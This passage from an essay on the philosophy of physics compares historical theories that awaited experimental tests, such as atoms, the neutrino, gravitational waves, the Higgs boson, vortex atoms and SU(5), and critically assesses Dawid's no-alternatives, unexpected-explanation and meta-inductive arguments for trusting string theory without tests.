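Richard Dawid thinks, as Ruiz de Olano and colleagues summarise his account, that Perrin's data were not enough and that supporters of atoms also had to convince their opponents that nothing else could explain the data. In *The Role of Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment in the Acceptance of Atomism*, Dawid (2020) adds that the episode changed what physicists count as a discovery, since they now accepted that someone could discover an object nobody can observe. This is plausible, but it concerns how people interpreted an experiment and doesn't show that they could have done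 without one. Before Perrin, the claim that atoms had no alternative was much weaker, because Ostwald had thermodynamics as an alternative. Earlier supporters of atoms also relied largely on data. Atoms helped to explain the behaviour of gases and solutions, electrolysis and the light that elements emit.

### The neutrino

In beta decay, a nucleus turns into a slightly lighter one and emits an electron. The nucleus always loses the same amount of energy, so every electron should have the same energy, but the electrons have all energies up to a maximum. Niels Bohr was willing to believe that energy is conserved only on average. In a letter of 4 December 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen neutral particle carries off the missing energy. He called it a "desperate remedy", but *Perspectives in High-Energy Physics* points out that it was also very conservative, because it preserved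 energy and momentum conservation.

Three years later Enrico Fermi built the particle into his theory of beta decay, which predicted how the electrons' energies should be distributed. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls used the theory to estimate how often a neutrino would react with matter. As *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A* (2018) quotes them, they concluded that "there is no practically possible way of observing the neutrino". One can see why from the figure that experimenters later measured. A neutrino from a reactor sees each hydrogen nucleus as a target of about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ cm². A cubic centimetre of water contains 6.7 × 10²² such nuclei, so the average distance before a hit is

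1/(6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ × 6.7 × 10²²) = 2.5 × 10²⁰ cm,

or about 260 light-years of water.

Most physicists came to accept the neutrino anyway. Fermi's theory worked, and the electrons' maximum energy matched the energy the nucleus lost, which was hard to understand if energy was conserved only on average. In 1936 Bethe and Robert Bacher still regretted that all the evidence was indirect and that there seemed to be no way to get any other kind, according to *Neutrinos and Particle Physics Models* (2019). James Allen added more indirect evidence in 1942. When a beryllium nucleus captures one of its atom's electrons, it turns into lithium and emits only a neutrino. Allen found that the lithium nucleus recoils, as it should if something invisible flies off the other way. *The formalism of neutrino oscillations* (2018) counts this among the evidence that the neutrino exists.

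Bethe and Peierls were right about the equipment of 1934, but they could not have known about nuclear reactors. In 1956 Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan put tanks of water next to a reactor at Savannah River in South Carolina, where about 10¹³ antineutrinos passed through every square centimetre each second. When an antineutrino hits a proton, it produces a positron and a neutron. The positron is destroyed at once in a flash of gamma rays, and a few microseconds later cadmium in the water captures the neutron and gives off another flash. Reines and Cowan recorded about three of these double flashes an hour. Their announcement of a detection in 1953 had met with scepticism, but this time the signal was clear and the rate agreed with the theory.

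### Gravitational waves

Einstein derived gravitational waves from general relativity in 1916. They are ripples in spacetime that travel at the speed of light and alternately stretch and squeeze distances. The sources known at the time were far too weak to detect. The Earth, for example, radiates only about 200 watts in gravitational waves as it orbits the Sun.

General relativity passed its early tests, but for decades it was unclear whether the theory predicts gravitational waves. In 1936 Einstein wrote to Max Born that he and a young collaborator, Nathan Rosen, had found that the waves do not exist (*Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity* quotes the letter). They had looked for an exact solution with flat wavefronts and found that the metric always became infinite somewhere, which they took as proof that there are no such waves.

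The journal *Physical Review* sent their paper to a referee, Howard Robertson, who objected. Einstein was furious, withdrew the paper and never published there again. But Robertson was right. The infinity came from the coordinates, not the geometry, much as lines of longitude meet at the North Pole although the ground there is ordinary. In suitable coordinates, the solution describes waves that spread out from a central line. Robertson explained this to Einstein's new assistant, Leopold Infeld, who told Einstein. *The Emergence of Gravitational Wave Science* (2016) says that Einstein had apparently noticed the flaw himself by then. Einstein kept the calculation, reversed the conclusion and published the paper elsewhere. Rosen continued to regard the waves as a formal construct without physical meaning, according to *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016).

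Physicists long argued about whether gravitational waves carry energy. In 1957 Richard Feynman convinced many of them that the waves do, by arguing that a passing wave would slide beads back and forth along a rough stick and so heat it. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a natural test, a pair of neutron stars that circle each other in less than eight hours. Their orbital period shortens by about 76 microseconds a year, which agrees to within a fraction of a percent with the predicted loss of energy to gravitational waves. This agreement left few people doubting that the waves exist.

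The first direct detection of a gravitational wave came in September 2015, from two black holes that had merged more than a billion light-years away. The wave changed the length of the detectors' 4 km arms by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m, about 1/400 the width of a proton.

### The Higgs boson

In the early 1960s theorists wanted to describe the weak force with a gauge symmetry, as they already did for electromagnetism. The symmetry requires force particles without mass, but the weak force has such a short range that its particles must be heavy. Adding a mass to the equations breaks the symmetry and leads to probabilities greater than one at high energies. In 1964 three groups avoided this problem by proposing a field that fills all of space and gives mass to the force particles that interact with it. Only Peter Higgs mentioned that the field should have its own particle. *Higgs in a box* (2022) recounts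 that the journal *Physics Letters* had rejected one of his papers because the editors saw no obvious relevance to physics.

The theory set only an upper limit on the particle's mass, about 800 GeV, above which the trouble with probabilities would return. Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, note that hardly any experiment before 1989 could have detected the particle. CERN's LEP accelerator then excluded masses up to 114.4 GeV. Its precise measurements of the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak force, also gave an upper limit of 157 GeV, because a Higgs boson slightly changes their properties through quantum effects. On 4 July 2012, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider announced a new particle with a mass of 125 GeV.

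By then the rest of the theory had a very good record. Experimenters had found weak neutral currents in 1973, the charm quark in 1974 and the W and Z bosons in 1983 (*A Historical Profile of the Higgs Boson*, 2012). Sources disagree about how far this had convinced people of the Higgs boson itself. Dawid's *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) describes "very strong and nearly unanimous trust" in the mechanism before the discovery. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) recalls that the community fully expected the particle. But *The theoretical physics ecosystem behind the discovery of the Higgs boson* (2016) says that many people regarded it as speculative until the discovery was announced.

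Mättig and Stöltzner have the best evidence, because they asked physicists at the collider in autumn 2011, before anyone knew whether the Standard Model's Higgs boson would turn up. The physicists were "rather undecided" about it, and a significant share preferred other explanations of mass. Part of the disagreement is about what people trusted, since Dawid means the general mechanism and leaves open whether the particle is elementary or has parts. Still, "nearly unanimous" seems too strong. People easily misremember how sure they were once they know the outcome, so historians should be careful with recollections of early confidence in any of these theories.

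### Vortex atoms

In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortex rings, similar to smoke rings, in the ether that physicists then believed filled space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that in a fluid without friction such a ring lasts forever and that two linked rings stay linked. This would explain why atoms are permanent. Rings with different knots and links could be different elements, and their vibrations could produce the colours of light that each element emits.

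Kragh (2017), in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, describes how a sizable group of mostly British physicists and mathematicians worked on the vortex atom theory for about two decades. They applied it to gases, chemical bonds, the periodic table and gravity. According to *Early Atomic Models* (2012), J. J. Thomson won the Adams Prize in 1882 with an essay on vortex atoms, fifteen years before he discovered the electron. Albert Michelson said that the theory "ought to be true even if it is not". People liked it because it needed so few assumptions. Maxwell noted that once a vortex ring was moving, the laws of the fluid determined everything else about it.

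The theory was hard to test because its mathematics was so difficult. Thomson's collaborator Peter Tait thought that deducing real phenomena from it might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. He had also written in 1876 that physicists must reject the theory if it could not explain gravity. Nobody derived gravity from vortices, but nobody proved that it was impossible either, so his condition for rejection was never met. The theory also ruled out very little. Kragh remarks that it could in principle account for chlorine's spectrum and atomic weight, but could equally have accounted for a different spectrum and weight.

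No experiment refuted vortex atoms. Thomson lost confidence in the theory because he could not show that the rings were stable, and most others gradually moved to different problems. In 1895 William Hicks still called it the best candidate for an ultimate theory. Soon afterwards the discovery of the electron and then the theory of relativity, which does not require an ether, removed its remaining appeal. The mathematics survived, because Tait's attempts to list all possible knots helped start modern knot theory. Kragh sees clear similarities to string theory in the method and the rhetoric, but not in the physics.

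### The simplest SU(5) theory

The unified theory that Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 was more attractive than most. It fit the particles of a generation into two sets and explained a puzzling fact about electric charge. One set has five particles, whose charges must add up to zero. The electron's charge is −1 and the neutrino's is 0, so each of the three down antiquarks must have a charge of exactly ⅓. The theory also predicted that a number measuring how the weak force mixes with hypercharge would be about 0.21, which agreed with the rough measurements of around 1980.

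The theory's new force particles have masses of nearly 10¹⁵ GeV, which no accelerator could reach. But they allow a proton to decay into a positron and a pion, and experimenters can look for this very slow decay by watching many protons at once. *Search for Proton Decay via p → νK+* (2014) gives the predicted lifetime as 10³¹ years, uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Three thousand tonnes of water contain about 10³³ protons, so about a hundred should decay each year. A detector of this size in an Ohio salt mine began looking for these decays in 1982 and found none.

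Later results strengthened the case against the simplest theory. *With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link* reports that by 1998 the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan had shown that this decay takes more than 1.6 × 10³³ years, while the theory allows at most 10³² years even on conservative assumptions. The mixing number had also turned out to be 0.23, which is enough to exclude the theory without any proton decay searches, according to *Supersymmetry and Grand Unification*.

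Grand unification survived as a general idea. The proton's lifetime grows as the fourth power of the mass of the new force particles, so if those particles are ten times heavier, the proton lives ten thousand times longer. Supersymmetric versions make them roughly that much heavier, but also introduce another kind of decay. In *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (August 2026), the Super-Kamiokande researchers wrote that the limits also rule out the predictions of the minimal supersymmetric version. But in *Proton decay and grand unification* (2009), Senjanović had called that version fully compatible with experiment. Whether it is ruled out depends on the masses assumed for the supersymmetric particles. *Upper Limit on the Proton Lifetime in Minimal Supersymetric SU(5)* (2021) found that, under one common set of assumptions, two newer detectors, JUNO in China and Hyper-Kamiokande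 in Japan, could test most of the surviving cases.

### Supersymmetry at collider energies

Supersymmetry gives every known particle a partner, and from about 1981 many theorists expected the partners to be light enough for a collider to produce. Their reason was the mass of the Higgs boson. Quantum corrections to the square of this mass grow with the square of the highest energy at which the theory holds. If the Standard Model holds up to the Planck energy, the corrections are more than 10³⁰ times larger than the square of the mass itself, so another number in the theory must cancel them almost perfectly, a coincidence physicists call unnatural. In a supersymmetric theory the partners' corrections automatically cancel those of the known particles, but only if the partners are not much heavier than about 1,000 GeV.

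The Large Hadron Collider has not found the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (2025), by the ATLAS Collaboration, excluded partners of the gluon below 2,250 GeV and partners of the quarks up to 1,700 GeV in the models it tested. Greco (2026), in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*, says that interest is shifting to more complex versions of the theory as these limits rise. *SUSY Highlights* (2025) reports several small excesses in the data but "still no clear sign of new physics". According to *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), the CMS experiment searched nearly every accessible region with its data from 2015 to 2018. Some regions remain open, and an upgrade of the collider will provide far more data.

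One related prediction did come true. The usual supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model requires a Higgs boson lighter than about 130 GeV, a much tighter limit than the Standard Model's own. This is some evidence for supersymmetry, but LEP's measurements had already pointed to a light Higgs boson without assuming it.

The searches cannot refute supersymmetry itself, because the symmetry sets no upper limit on the partners' masses. Theorists got their limit from naturalness, and Mättig and Stöltzner note that nobody has defined how much cancellation is too much. The expectation that the partners would be near 1,000 GeV has failed in the forms most theorists had in mind. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) grants that naturalness has a real track record but argues that this record does not justify trusting it in new cases.

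### What the successes had in common

| Theory | Proposed | Settled | Wait | Main grounds for belief before that | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 1808 | 1908 | 100 years | Laws of proportion, successful predictions about gases | Confirmed |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 years | General relativity, then the neutron stars' shrinking orbit | Confirmed |
| Neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | 26 years | Conservation of energy, success of Fermi's theory | Confirmed |
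| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years | Needed for consistent masses, discovery of the W and Z | Confirmed |
| Vortex atoms | 1867 | By about 1900 | About 30 years | Mathematical appeal, few assumptions | Abandoned |
| Simplest SU(5) | 1974 | Mid-1980s | About 10 years | Explains charges, fits the known particles | Excluded |
| Supersymmetry near 1,000 GeV | About 1981 | Not fully | 45 years so far | Naturalness | Not found |

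The length of a theory's wait for a test is little evidence of whether the theory is true. String theory has waited for about fifty years as a theory of gravity, half as long as atomic theory waited before experiments confirmed it.

Mathematical appeal did not separate the theories that succeeded from those that failed. Vortex atoms and SU(5) were among the most admired theories of their time, but both failed. Some physicists found the Higgs mechanism, which was later confirmed, contrived because it introduced a new kind of field solely to create mass and did not predict the masses of the quarks.

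A better guide is whether evidence accumulated during the wait for a decisive measurement, as it did for each of the confirmed theories. The successes of the kinetic theory, the recoiling lithium nucleus, the shrinking orbit and the limits from LEP were all partial tests that the theories could have failed. Vortex atoms had only vague agreements with experiment, and SU(5)'s one good number fit less well as the measurements improved. Most of the theories that eventually succeeded could therefore be tested indirectly before anyone could detect the thing itself.

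Three of the four confirmed theories also extended a framework that experiments had already tested, and rejecting the new claim would have required some other change to that framework. Without the neutrino, physicists would have had to give up the conservation of energy. Without gravitational waves, they would have needed another account of how gravity adjusts when its source moves. Without a Higgs boson, something else would have had to keep probabilities from exceeding one at around 1,000 GeV, so the Large Hadron Collider was almost certain to find something. Atoms are the exception, at least in Dalton's time, although the kinetic theory later applied Newton's mechanics to them. SU(5) and supersymmetry also build on tested theories, but if both are false, the Standard Model works just as well at the energies experiments can reach.

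This pattern makes sense, but it isn't a reliable rule. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained the irregular motion of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost where he said it would be. He later explained Mercury's orbit the same way, again protecting a well-tested theory, as Pauli did after him. But that planet does not exist, and physicists had to change the theory instead. Nineteenth-century physicists also thought that light waves needed an ether.

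Seven cases are too few to establish any rule, particularly for someone who already knows how they ended. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with whether a theory is true, and a coin toss decides whether each theory has it. The feature has a 1 in 128 chance of being present in all four successes and absent from the other three. A historian who considers a hundred such features has a better than even chance of finding at least one that fits this pattern.

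### Why there is no success rate

Four of the seven theories in the table succeeded, but this doesn't mean that an untested theory has a 57% chance of being right, because a different author would have chosen different cases. Kragh describes a 1980s project that compared rules about scientific progress with sixteen historical episodes. He says one of its obvious weaknesses was that the selection was rather arbitrary and another selection would have given a different result.

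The selection is also biased, because successful theories get into textbooks and most failures disappear. As Kragh puts it, "history is written by the victors". Suppose physicists propose 100 theories that nobody can test at the time, and 5 of them are right. If people remember 4 of those 5 but only 5 of the 95 wrong ones, a historian will know of nine theories and find that nearly half succeeded, even though the true rate is 5%.

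Forgotten failures are easy to find. Arthur Eddington spent years deriving the constants of nature from pure thought. Kragh writes that Eddington blamed the experiments when they disagreed with him. In late 2015 the Large Hadron Collider seemed to show signs of a particle at 750 GeV, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it. The signal vanished the following year when more data came in, and few people could now name any of those theories.

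It is also unclear what to count. The Higgs mechanism had several rivals, including technicolour, in which a new strong force takes the place of the Higgs field. If each rival counts as a separate theory, there is one success and several failures instead of just one success. SU(5) can count as one failure or, together with the many other unified theories, as part of an idea that is still undecided. Vortex atoms faded without a test, and other theories may also count as neither successes nor failures because everyone stopped working on them.

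Even a complete and unbiased list would mix extrapolations that carried very different risks. The Higgs boson is only about 1.4 times as heavy as the Z boson, which physicists had already studied in detail. Molecules are roughly a thousand times smaller than anything visible under a light microscope in Perrin's time. A theory of the Planck scale concerns energies about 10¹⁵ times those of the Large Hadron Collider. No theory in the table extrapolated that far and then passed a test. The closest is SU(5), which extrapolated from about 100 GeV to nearly 10¹⁵ GeV on the assumption that no new physics appears in between, and its simplest version was wrong.

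## Arguments for trusting a theory without testing it

There is no historical success rate for untested theories, but physicists form opinions about them. Wolchover (2026) reports in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* that a typical particle theorist at a prestigious university still thinks string theory has a good chance of being at least partly right. The physicist Lee Smolin blamed the theory's popularity on groupthink in his 2006 book *The Trouble with Physics*. Richard Dawid, a philosopher with a doctorate in physics, thinks trusting an untested theory can be reasonable and has tried to work out when.

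### Dawid's three arguments

The no-alternatives argument starts from the fact that physicists have looked hard for another theory that solves the same problem and found none. String theorists often say this about string theory as a way to combine gravity with the other forces.

Dawid also thinks a theory is more credible if it explains things that nobody built it to explain. Theorists first developed string theory around 1970 to describe the strong force. It did this badly, partly because it contained an unwanted massless particle, but in 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz realised that this particle behaves like a graviton. Supporters also cite the theory's later count of black hole states.

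Finally, the meta-inductive argument relies on the track record of particle physics. Earlier theories that people trusted for similar reasons, especially parts of the Standard Model, later passed experimental tests.

Dawid claims that these three arguments can raise the probability that a theory is viable, not that they can prove it. He defines a viable theory as one that agrees with all the data that anyone could collect within some range, such as up to a certain energy. He says that no theory in any science has ever been conclusively established in this way, and he doesn't expect one to be. By his definition, a claim that no possible experiment could bear on is trivially viable, so the arguments can't help us judge whether it is true. They may therefore apply to string theory, from which physicists hope to extract predictions one day, but not to a claim about space at a tenth of the Planck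 length, if no instrument could ever probe it.

All three arguments support a theory by suggesting that few possible theories fit what physicists already know. If there are few, the one they have found is more likely to be right. Physicists would expect a search for alternatives to fail if few exist. They would also expect a theory with few rivals to be more likely to solve problems it wasn't designed to solve. For example, suppose a field has five problems, each solved by exactly one of the possible theories, and theorists find the theory that solves one of them. If there are 100 possible theories and chance determines which one solves each problem, theirs has a 4% chance of solving at least one of the other four. If there are only two possible theories, the chance is 94%.

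Dawid concedes that each argument is weak by itself. A search for rival theories may fail because physicists aren't clever enough. A theory may explain more than expected because the problems are linked, rather than because the theory is special. Carlip's explanation of why so many theories get the same black hole entropy would be such a link. And the good record of earlier theories helps only if the new theory resembles them. But Dawid thinks the arguments can support one another. If theories without known rivals have usually succeeded, physicists' searches for rivals have probably been good enough.

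Dawid also points out that physicists consider the absence of alternatives even when they have data. In the late 1990s, two groups found that distant supernovae were fainter than expected and inferred that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The measurements were clear, but it took several years to rule out other explanations, such as dust that dims the light. In *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal *Inference*, Dawid argues that if the absence of alternatives matters there, it can't be worthless where data are missing. This seems right as far as it goes, but new data did much to rule out dust, since supernovae even farther away turned out brighter than dust would have allowed.

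### What a failed search is worth

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned the first argument into a theorem about probabilities. They assume that a failed search for rivals to a theory is evidence about the theory only because it is evidence about how many rivals exist. A rival must fit the existing data, meet the same theoretical requirements and make different predictions. They also assume that having more rivals never makes the search more likely to fail or the theory more likely to be right, and sometimes makes both less likely. Under these assumptions, a failed search raises the theory's probability, even if there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as nobody is certain that there are.

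The theorem doesn't say how large the increase is. For an illustration, suppose that the number of rivals is either small or large:

| | Few rivals exist | Many rivals exist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the search | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the theory is right | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance that people search and find no rival | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Before the search, the theory's probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275. After a failed search, the probability that few rivals exist is

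(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6,

so the theory's probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. The failure does support the theory, but hardly enough to change anyone's mind.

Now suppose that a machine does the search and would miss existing rivals only 10% of the time. If it finds none, the probability that few rivals exist rises to 0.9 and the theory's probability to about 0.46. If it finds a rival, these probabilities fall to 0.1 and about 0.10. Under these assumptions, the two results are equally likely, so the theory's probability still averages 0.275. A string theorist who orders this search therefore can't expect it to favor string theory, although either result will probably be informative.

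In general, a failed search raises the theory's probability by

p(1 − p)(t₁ − t₂)(f₁ − f₂)/P(F).

Here p is the initial probability that few rivals exist, t₁ and t₂ are the theory's probabilities with few and with many rivals, f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities of a failed search in the same two cases, and P(F) is the overall probability of a failed search. The machine matters because it increases f₁ − f₂ from 0.3 to 0.8. But even a perfect search could not raise the theory's probability above t₁, which is 0.5.

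The result also depends heavily on p. If someone starts with a probability of only 0.05 that few rivals exist, the human search raises the theory's probability from 0.07 to 0.08, and the machine's search raises it to 0.19. The philosopher Tushar Menon has argued that the no-alternatives argument is significant only with implausible starting probabilities. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary values are reasonable in a field with a good record. This reply makes the no-alternatives argument depend on the meta-inductive one.

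In an "empiricist note" on the theorem, Philippe van Basshuysen objects that it can't convince anyone who doesn't already accept this kind of evidence. It can't convince someone who is sure that infinitely many theories fit any data. But that person also has no reason to trust the next prediction of a well-tested theory, since infinitely many other theories would fit the same tests and predict something else.

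### Rivals that nobody has thought of

The machine's 10% is the least certain number in the illustration. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that already fitted their evidence and were later accepted, and concluded that today's scientists are probably missing some too. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, considers this a richer challenge than the familiar observation that many successful theories turned out to be false.

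A thorough search for alternatives can still miss a better theory, as the history of Mercury's orbit shows. The orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian gravity predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall tried to explain this by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2 + δ. The change turns the ellipse by about an extra πδ radians per orbit, so the observed 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians requires a δ of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. A machine could have tried billions of exponents and many other forces without ever considering that gravity might be the curvature of spacetime.

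A machine trained on human physics may have the same blind spots as physicists because it learns from what they wrote. String theorists wrote most of the top-cited papers in fundamental physics for many years, as Dawid himself has pointed out. The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude, shows that a machine can help find something experts had missed for more than a century. But the target there was clear. A rival theory may need concepts that nobody has defined, and then it's unclear what the machine should look for.

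People can partly measure how much a machine misses when it searches for theories. Shalyt and colleagues propose training a model on physics from before general relativity, which would test whether it can find that theory. A good result would be encouraging, but every such test uses a theory that humans eventually found, so a machine could pass them all and still miss theories that are harder for both humans and machines to find.

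Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger's model allows for this problem by including how difficult the search is for whoever carries it out. They concede that a failed search may support the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for us more than it supports the theory. Suppose there is an even chance that the machine has human blind spots, in which case its search fails 90% of the time however many rivals exist. A failed search then raises the theory's probability only to 0.34, barely more than the human search did. The probability that the machine has blind spots rises from 0.5 to 0.64, exactly as much as the probability that few rivals exist.

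How well people search also depends on what they already believe. Oriti wants physicists to construct as many alternatives as possible to the favoured theory and compare them all, even while the favourite is doing well. He wants them to develop rivals rather than just tolerate them, because a new theory needs years of work before anyone can compare it fairly with an old one. If nearly everybody works on string theory because it has no rivals, the lack of rivals stops being informative. In the illustration, if a half-hearted search would fail to find a rival 85% of the time even when many exist, its failure raises the theory's probability only from 0.275 to 0.28. In *Realism and the absence of rivals*, Dellsén also argues that the likelihood of undiscovered rivals depends crucially on social factors such as how a scientific community is organised.

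Dawid agrees with some of this. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, Dawid (2020) says that his view is a reason to pursue other research programmes, not to suppress them. This fits the model, in which only a serious search for alternatives can add much support for a theory. But a community that is already convinced of the theory may not fund such a search.

### Proofs of uniqueness and what they assume

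A proof that string theory has no rivals would be better than a failed search for them. The bootstrap calculations aim at something like this, and theorists made much progress with them in 2026. In *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026) started with the most supersymmetric field theory in four dimensions, which doesn't include gravity. They asked what corrections it can have at higher energies if collisions of four, five and six particles must be consistent with one another. They also assumed a symmetry for collisions of six spinless particles. As they applied more constraints, the allowed corrections converged on those in Veneziano's formula.

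That evidence was numerical. In October, Huang, Wan and colleagues solved the equations exactly in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (2026). They proved, under some further explicit assumptions, that Veneziano's formula is the only solution. But when gravity is included, the corresponding conditions also allow an amplitude that doesn't come from string theory, in which infinitely many particles with different spins all have the same mass. Excluding it requires assuming that the lightest massive particles have only finitely many spins. *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026) reaches Veneziano's formula another way but also needs an extra assumption, that amplitudes fall off very quickly at high energies. Cheung and three colleagues had made much the same assumption in 2025.

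Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of string theory, called that assumption "sophistry" because strings were already known to have this property. Sabine Hossenfelder compared string theory to a zombie in 2024, but weeks later she said that an earlier bootstrap paper, also co-written by Cheung, strengthened the case for it. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a different approach to quantum gravity, questioned the more basic assumption that particles collide in flat space, since spacetime may fluctuate too strongly at the relevant energies for that to make sense. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's coauthors, answered that any full theory of quantum gravity should predict what happens in flat space, whatever else it predicts (Wolchover quotes all four). Even if Remmen is right, such a theory's predictions could still violate the other assumptions.

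Rovelli (2016) argues in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* that every theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions. Rovelli, a founder of loop quantum gravity, says that its supporters also think it has no alternative. They want a quantum theory of gravity with no fixed background spacetime, whereas string theorists start from particle physics and want one theory to explain gravity and the other forces. Each group can therefore truthfully say that it has found no alternative to its own theory.

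A uniqueness theorem still improves on this, because people can see exactly which assumptions they would have to deny to reject its conclusion. But it can't make the conclusion any safer than those assumptions. If a physicist thinks there is a 30% chance that all of them hold, the theorem alone justifies only 30% confidence in strings.

### The ether had no alternatives either

Nowry (2024), in *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, argues that Dawid's arguments would have supported the ether just as well as string theory. Nineteenth-century physicists knew of no wave without a medium, so they had no alternative to an ether that carries light. The ether also explained more than people had expected. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel proposed that moving glass partly drags along the ether inside it, to explain why the Earth's motion doesn't affect how a prism bends starlight.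 His formula also implies that flowing water carries light along at a fraction 1 − 1/n² of the water's speed, where n is the refractive index. For water that fraction is 0.43, which is what Albert Michelson and Edward Morley measured in 1886. The ether theory also followed an earlier success, since treating sound as a wave in a medium had worked very well.

A year later, Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. They expected the pattern of light in their instrument to shift by 0.4 of the distance between neighboring bright bands, but the shift was less than a twentieth of that.

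Nowry's counterexample is Henri Poincaré's later version of the ether theory, which Nowry describes as refuted. This weakens the example, because Poincaré's theory makes the same predictions as special relativity. In his theory, moving clocks slow down and moving rulers contract so that nobody can detect the ether. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger count theories with identical predictions as one theory, so Poincaré's theory was viable by Dawid's definition. The ether theory of 1880 is the better counterexample, because it had much the same kinds of support and made a false prediction.

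Dawid's definition keeps Poincaré's ether from being a counterexample to his arguments, but it also weakens what they establish. Most people who want a fundamental theory want to know what the world is made of, and string theory could be viable in the sense that Poincaré's ether was even if strings do not exist.

### Whether the record carries over

The meta-inductive argument has attracted the most criticism. The philosopher Cristin Chall thinks it adds nothing, because when physicists build a new theory on an old one, the old theory's successful predictions already count as ordinary evidence for the new one. Dawid's account suggests a reply. The Standard Model's successes support every theory that reduces to the Standard Model, including those nobody has thought of, so they can't favour string theory over its unknown rivals. The meta-inductive argument is instead based on how often physicists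 in this field have found the right theory when they could find only one.

That answer is fair, but it relies on a thin track record. Dawid's main example is the Higgs mechanism. In *String Theory and Post-Empiricism*, Woit (2014) objects that the Standard Model had passed a huge number of tests before 2012, whereas string theory has passed none. He adds that the Higgs mechanism did have alternatives, such as technicolour, although they were more complicated. Dawid and his coauthors answer that the trust concerned only the general mechanism. But the more general an idea is, the fewer alternatives it will have, so a theorist can often eliminate rivals by describing the theory more vaguely. Dawid admits that such vagueness is a problem, but thinks it affects trust in tested theories too.

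Nowry also points to a failure, supersymmetry at collider energies, which had the same kind of support. Besides stabilising the Higgs boson's mass, it made the strengths of three forces meet at a single energy and provided a particle that could be dark matter, and nobody had designed it to do either. The Large Hadron Collider has not found it. One can reply that the no-alternatives argument never applied, because physicists had proposed other explanations for the Higgs boson's mass. Still, the unexpected explanations impressed many theorists.

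Nowry also suspects that Dawid neglects base rates. Suppose that 10 theories succeeded, 9 of them with no known rivals, and 90 failed, 30 of them with no known rivals. Only 9 of the 39 theories without known rivals succeeded, or 23%, so a lack of rivals is weaker evidence than it looks from the successes alone. Since people forget most failed theories, nobody knows the real numbers.

The record doesn't help with claims that nobody can ever test. Dawid says that whenever an experiment tests a theory people had trusted for non-empirical reasons, it also tests those reasons. He concedes that this can't happen for the multiverse, the idea that there are many universes beyond our reach, and is undecided about whether his arguments apply there. The cosmologist George Ellis quoted this concession and wrote "Precisely so" in his reply to Dawid's letter.

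### Trusting, relying and pursuing

Ellis was much more hostile at first. In 2014 he and the astrophysicist Joseph Silk published a comment in *Nature* that called on physicists to defend the integrity of their subject. They rejected the idea that a sufficiently elegant theory needs no experimental test, and worried that this idea would damage public confidence in science at a time when some politicians were questioning climate change and evolution. By 2017 Ellis accepted that a theory can gain support before anyone observes what it predicts, and gave gravitational waves as an example.

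Part of the quarrel was about the word "confirm". In Bayesian philosophy, evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, but a physicist who hears that a theory is confirmed thinks the matter is settled. Rovelli complains that some string theorists were happy to benefit from the confusion. He thinks the important distinction is between speculative theories and reliable ones, which people routinely trust with their lives, and that only experiment can make a speculative theory reliable. Dawid suggests that readers who dislike the term "non-empirical confirmation" can replace it with "non-empirical assessment", and he agrees that conclusive confirmation has to come from experiment.

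They still disagree about how credible a theory can become without experiments. Rovelli cites the string theorist Joseph Polchinski, who put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%, far higher than the no-alternatives argument gives with any of the numbers used above. Rovelli also lists predictions by string theorists that turned out wrong, including a negative cosmological constant, black holes at CERN and deviations from Newton's law of gravity below a millimetre. These failures must make string theory less credible if successes would have made it more credible. But many of the predictions came from particular models, and the failure of a model that already seemed unlikely lowers the theory's credibility only slightly.

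Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, thinks both sides confuse believing a theory with pursuing it. If the three arguments show only that string theory is worth working on, critics don't need to accuse string theorists of abandoning the scientific method, and Dawid doesn't need to extend it. This fits what many string theorists say. Woit reports that they often tell him few ideas extend the known theories without running into contradictions, so those that do deserve a lot of attention. He says Edward Witten has defended this argument in public, and he considers it a serious one.

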